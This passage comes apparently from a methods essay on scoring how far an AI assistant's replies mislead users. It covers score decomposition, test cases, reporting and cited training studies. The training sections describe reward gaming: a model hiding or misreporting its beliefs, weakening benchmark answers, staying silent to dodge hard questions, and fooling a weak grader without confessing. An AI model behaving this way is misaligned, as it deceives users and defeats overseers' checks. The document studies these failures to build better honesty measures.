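In every row, the first score equals the second plus the third, apart from rounding. If the drugs are safe together, for instance, −0.42 is the sum of −1.42 and +1.00. This follows from the definition of the score. Call the user's prior *b*₀, the belief after the actual reply *b*, and the belief after a candid reply *k*. Adding and subtracting the distance from the target to *k* gives

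$$D(q\|b) - D(q\|b_0) = \big[D(q\|b) - D(q\|k)\big] + \big[D(q\|k) - D(q\|b_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of replying selectively instead of candidly. The second is the effect a candid reply would have had. If the target is the truth and the second bracket is positive, a candid reply would have misled the user. The equation holds for any target and any measure of distance, as long as every term uses the same target.

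The split matters most when a developer fixes one fault at a time. Suppose the developer removes the operator's incentive, so that the assistant becomes candid, but doesn't improve how it reads studies. If the drugs are safe together, the score against the truth rises from −0.42 to +1.00. Someone looking only at that score would conclude that making the assistant honest had backfired. The split shows that misreading the studies adds a full bit to the score, which the concealment had been offsetting.

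A negative first bracket computed against the truth therefore does not prove that the assistant was candid. The assistant may have hidden a false belief and the user may have been lucky. To judge honesty, a tester should compute the same bracket against the assistant's belief, which gives +1.16 here.

A second candid answer, based on a correct reading of the study, can split the honest error into a part from the misreading and a part from the study. Suppose this answer would have brought the user to 0.25. If the drugs are safe together, the original candid reply's +1.00 is +1.32 from the misreading and −0.32 from the study, which would have moved the user toward the truth. If the drugs interact, the reply's −0.81 is −1.49 from the misreading and +0.68 from the study, so the study was misleading and the assistant's misreading corrected for it by accident.

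A tester can't add scores measured against different targets, such as the +1.16 for dishonesty and the +1.00 for honest error. A candid answer can also score badly because users misunderstood it, so the tester should check what they took it to mean before blaming the assistant's beliefs. When separate groups of users supply the three beliefs, a chance error in the group that reads the candid answer changes how the total is split between lack of candor and honest error. If that group's average distance comes out 0.2 bits too high, lack of candor looks 0.2 bits smaller and honest error 0.2 bits larger, while the total stays the same.

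### Test cases

The tester should try a measure on cases with known answers before using it on real conversations. The table gives the expected scores for the pairs recommended above for harm and for honesty.

| Case | Harm score | Honesty score | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Positive | Zero | A positive honesty score means the target contains the truth instead of the sender's belief |
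| Lucky deception | Negative | Positive | A negative honesty score has the same cause; a positive harm score means the tester is counting intent |
| Overclaiming, over many questions | Positive on average | Positive | The scoring rule is improper, or someone has rounded beliefs to yes or no |
| Silence that preserves a false belief | Zero | Positive | An honesty score of zero means the comparison belief is the prior |
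| Honest reply to a better-informed receiver | Negative | Zero | A positive honesty score means the comparison belief is the prior |

If the drugs are in fact safe together, the candid reply about the misread study is an honest error and the selective reply is a lucky deception. These two cases are particularly useful when a language model judges honesty directly. Velutharambath and colleagues examined the reasons a Mistral model gave when it mistook deceptive texts for truthful ones, and concluded that it tended to treat factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty. A judge that does this would rate the lucky deception as honest and the honest error as dishonest.

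To test overclaiming, the tester can use an assistant that gives each of many claims a probability of 0.55 but calls them all nearly certain, moving users from 0.50 to 0.95. If 55% of the claims are true, the logarithmic score averages +0.99 bits with either comparison belief, while the absolute distance averages slightly below zero.

Testing how a measure handles silence takes two cases. In one, the assistant leaves out a drug interaction that the user asked about. In the other, it leaves out something irrelevant, such as the color of the tablet. If the measure flags the irrelevant omission, the candid answer it uses as a benchmark includes too much.

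Soós and colleagues score "I do not know" as an incorrect answer. This is reasonable for a measure of learning, but it treats ignorance and false belief alike. Suppose two readers begin by answering "I do not know" to all six questions, and both end with three right answers. Both have gained 50 percentage points, even though one still doesn't know the remaining three answers and the other now has three false beliefs. The researchers do separate these outcomes when they calibrate their simulated reader, but a misleadingness score needs to separate them in the result itself.

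The recommended honesty pair has a weakness when the receiver is better informed than the assistant. The honest list of ingredients that took a pharmacist from 0.20 to 0.90 is itself the candid answer, so it correctly scores zero. But suppose the assistant guesses that the pharmacist would recognize an ingredient and leaves the list out, so the pharmacist stays at 0.20. Measured against the assistant's own belief of 0.20, hiding the list scores −1.97 bits, which wrongly counts it as helping the pharmacist. If the target is instead 0.90, the belief that the ingredients and the pharmacist's knowledge jointly support, hiding the list scores +1.65 bits. Testers who study conversations with experts should use that pooled target, even when they are testing honesty.

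Existing measures fail in some of these cases. The MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues gives the right result for honest error and lucky deception, but it misses silence and can miss overclaiming. Belief misalignment, as a measure of harm, also gives the right result for honest error and lucky deception, but it fails on overclaiming. Both measures are still useful, but these failures limit the claims they can support.

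### What to report

The report should name the target, the comparison belief and the scoring rule, and give the average score in its original units with an uncertainty range. It should give the number of distinct questions as well as the number of conversations. If the tester elicited beliefs with several phrasings or wrote several candid answers, the report should also give the range of results.

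Such a statement can be short, as in this invented example: "Over 200 drug pairs, the assistant's replies left users 0.30 bits further from the truth than users who got no reply. Candid replies would have left them 0.10 bits closer. Lack of candor therefore left users 0.40 bits further from the truth than they would otherwise have been." A reader can tell from this that the assistant knew enough to help and that its selectiveness caused the harm. The 0.30 figure alone could also have come from an honest assistant that knew very little.

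Percentages are best avoided, because the score's zero point depends on the comparison belief.

### What each benchmark would reward in training

A system trained on a score will tend to find whatever raises its reward, including behavior the measure's designer didn't foresee. The argument in this subsection is based on the formulas, not experimental evidence.

The comparison belief matters less in training than in evaluation. Many training methods sample several replies to the same question and reinforce those that score better than the group's average. The comparison belief adds the same amount to every reply's score, so subtracting the average removes it. It still matters if the developer keeps only replies with scores below zero, or if the system can influence the comparison. For example, measured against the truth, the soothing reply about interacting drugs scores 2.81 bits because a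 candid answer would have raised the user's belief from 0.10 to 0.70. If the same training also shapes the candid answer, the system could learn to write one that raises the belief only to 0.15, and the score would fall to 0.58 with the soothing reply unchanged. An earlier, frozen version of the system should therefore write the candid answers.

A truth-based target rewards luck on any one question, but over many questions a proper scoring rule makes it best to convey a calibrated probability. Such a target can still reinforce a selective reply over a candid one, as it would in the worked case with safe drugs. If an assistant's beliefs in some field are usually worse than its users', training on the truth could teach it to hide those beliefs. Training could also improve the beliefs, which would be preferable, but the reward doesn't determine which happens first.

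If the benchmark is the assistant's own belief, the assistant has a reason to misreport that belief. With a benchmark based on the evidence, the score doesn't depend on luck or on what the assistant says it believes. But if the expert panel or model that reads the evidence makes a systematic mistake, the assistant will learn to repeat it.

If the prior is the target, saying nothing gets the best possible score. Silence also scores best when a developer penalizes positive scores but gives no credit for negative ones. A calibrated assistant that moves users from 0.50 to 0.90 averages −0.53 bits, which is better than silence. If only the harmful cases count, the same assistant receives an average penalty of 0.23 bits, and silence receives none. Bertomeu and Cheynel see a comparable risk in their economic model. They expect that a sender whose costs grow without limit would refuse to communicate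 if it could. To keep an assistant from evading every hard question, a developer has to reward it for informing people.

### Training experiments

None of the experiments discussed here trains one assistant on all five benchmarks and compares the results, but several recent ones test parts of the argument.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the evidence with the truth. The researchers trained image-processing models to search for hidden answers and decide when they had seen enough. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. After the model lifts two cups without finding it, the evidence supports a probability of one half for each remaining cup. A reward for correct final answers also rewards a lucky guess. The researchers instead based the reward on the exact probabilities, which the simulator can calculate. Lifting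 another cup then gives a reward of about 0, and guessing gives about −7.4, even if the guess is right.

They tested three models on three sets of tasks, two of which were not used in training. The evidence-based reward raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Two standard methods that rewarded only correct final answers lowered it by 1.0 and 5.1 points on average. A third method, which added a language-model judge that saw the hidden answer and rewarded true statements of belief, raised accuracy by 7.9 points. On new versions of the training games, models trained with the evidence-based reward gave 35% to 43% of their answers too early, compared with 59% to 94% for models trained with the judge.

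This is good evidence that rewarding luck can hurt training, but it doesn't show that the truth is the wrong target. The methods also differed in other ways. The evidence-based method compared several possible actions at the same point in a game, while the others learned from whole games. Even a reward for correct answers favors lifting another cup on average, since a guess succeeds half the time and a further lift nearly guarantees success. That reward is just noisier. When the evidence supports 0.50, an overclaim that moves a user from 0.50 to 0.95 scores +1.20 bits every time if measured against the evidence, but only on average if measured against the truth. A developer who can calculate what the evidence supports should therefore expect the AI to learn faster when scored against it, but not to end up with a different best policy.

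The judge's reward, which was the share of the model's stated claims that were true, has a separate flaw. "Cup 2 or cup 4" earned one half, and "cup 4" earned 1 or 0, which also averages one half. Overclaiming would therefore not lower a model's average reward, just as with the absolute distance, whereas a proper scoring rule would have penalized it.

Two other studies support truth-based rewards that use such a rule. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model with the logarithm of the probability that a reader assigned to the true answer after reading the model's text. This reward is the truth-based misleadingness score with its sign reversed, apart from the constant that depends on the comparison belief. The trained model, a version of Llama 2 7B, wrote statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Its readers' forecasts were about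 as accurate as those of people reading text from models trained for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) scores the model's stated confidence instead of a reader's belief. Its reward adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. If a model gives its answer a 0.55 probability of being correct, claiming 0.95 would bring an average Brier penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for claiming 0.55. The paper proves that this kind of reward favors answers that are both accurate and well calibrated, and reports that training on correctness alone often harms calibration. The method has no receiver, so it can't detect a true but misleading selection of facts.

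Rewards based on readers can also help choose texts. Soós and colleagues used their simulated reader to select science articles. In a second study with human readers, these articles led to more correct answers than articles selected by a strong baseline. However, the study measured learning, and the articles' writers had no incentive to mislead.

The dialogue study by Abdulhai and colleagues reported that training against deception reduced it by 77.6%, but the model also lost about a quarter of its task reward. The untrained model scored 0.52 on task reward. When they used another method, called KTO, the score fell to 0.39 with training only against deception and to 0.40 with training only for task reward. Some of the lost reward may therefore come from the training methods rather than from making the model more honest.

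Sin and colleagues had their models list, before each action, which answers they still considered possible. When the researchers rewarded one model only for the accuracy of this list, the model's accuracy stayed at about 24.5% on the training games and fell on the two other sets of tasks, from 18.2% to 14.6% and from 34.0% to 19.7%. Rewarding the actions worked much better. Models trained that way rarely answered when the evidence was insufficient and their own list still included several possibilities, although their lists were not consistently more accurate. This suggests that rewarding an AI assistant for reporting its beliefs accurately might not make its other statements match those reports. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested the list-only reward on just one model, and none of the models had a user to inform.

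OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to keep such reports honest. After its main answer, a model writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Most failures to confess came from real confusion. When the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession, the model learned to fool it in the main answer, but its confessions became more accurate.

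OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and admitting a broken instruction is different from reporting a probability. If the approach does carry over to factual beliefs, it limits how developers can use the reported beliefs. A model has little reason to misreport its belief as long as the report can't lower its reward. If developers trained the main answer to match that report, honest reports could again lower its reward. They can avoid this by training the main answer on the truth or the evidence and using the honesty score only in tests that never affect the model's reward.
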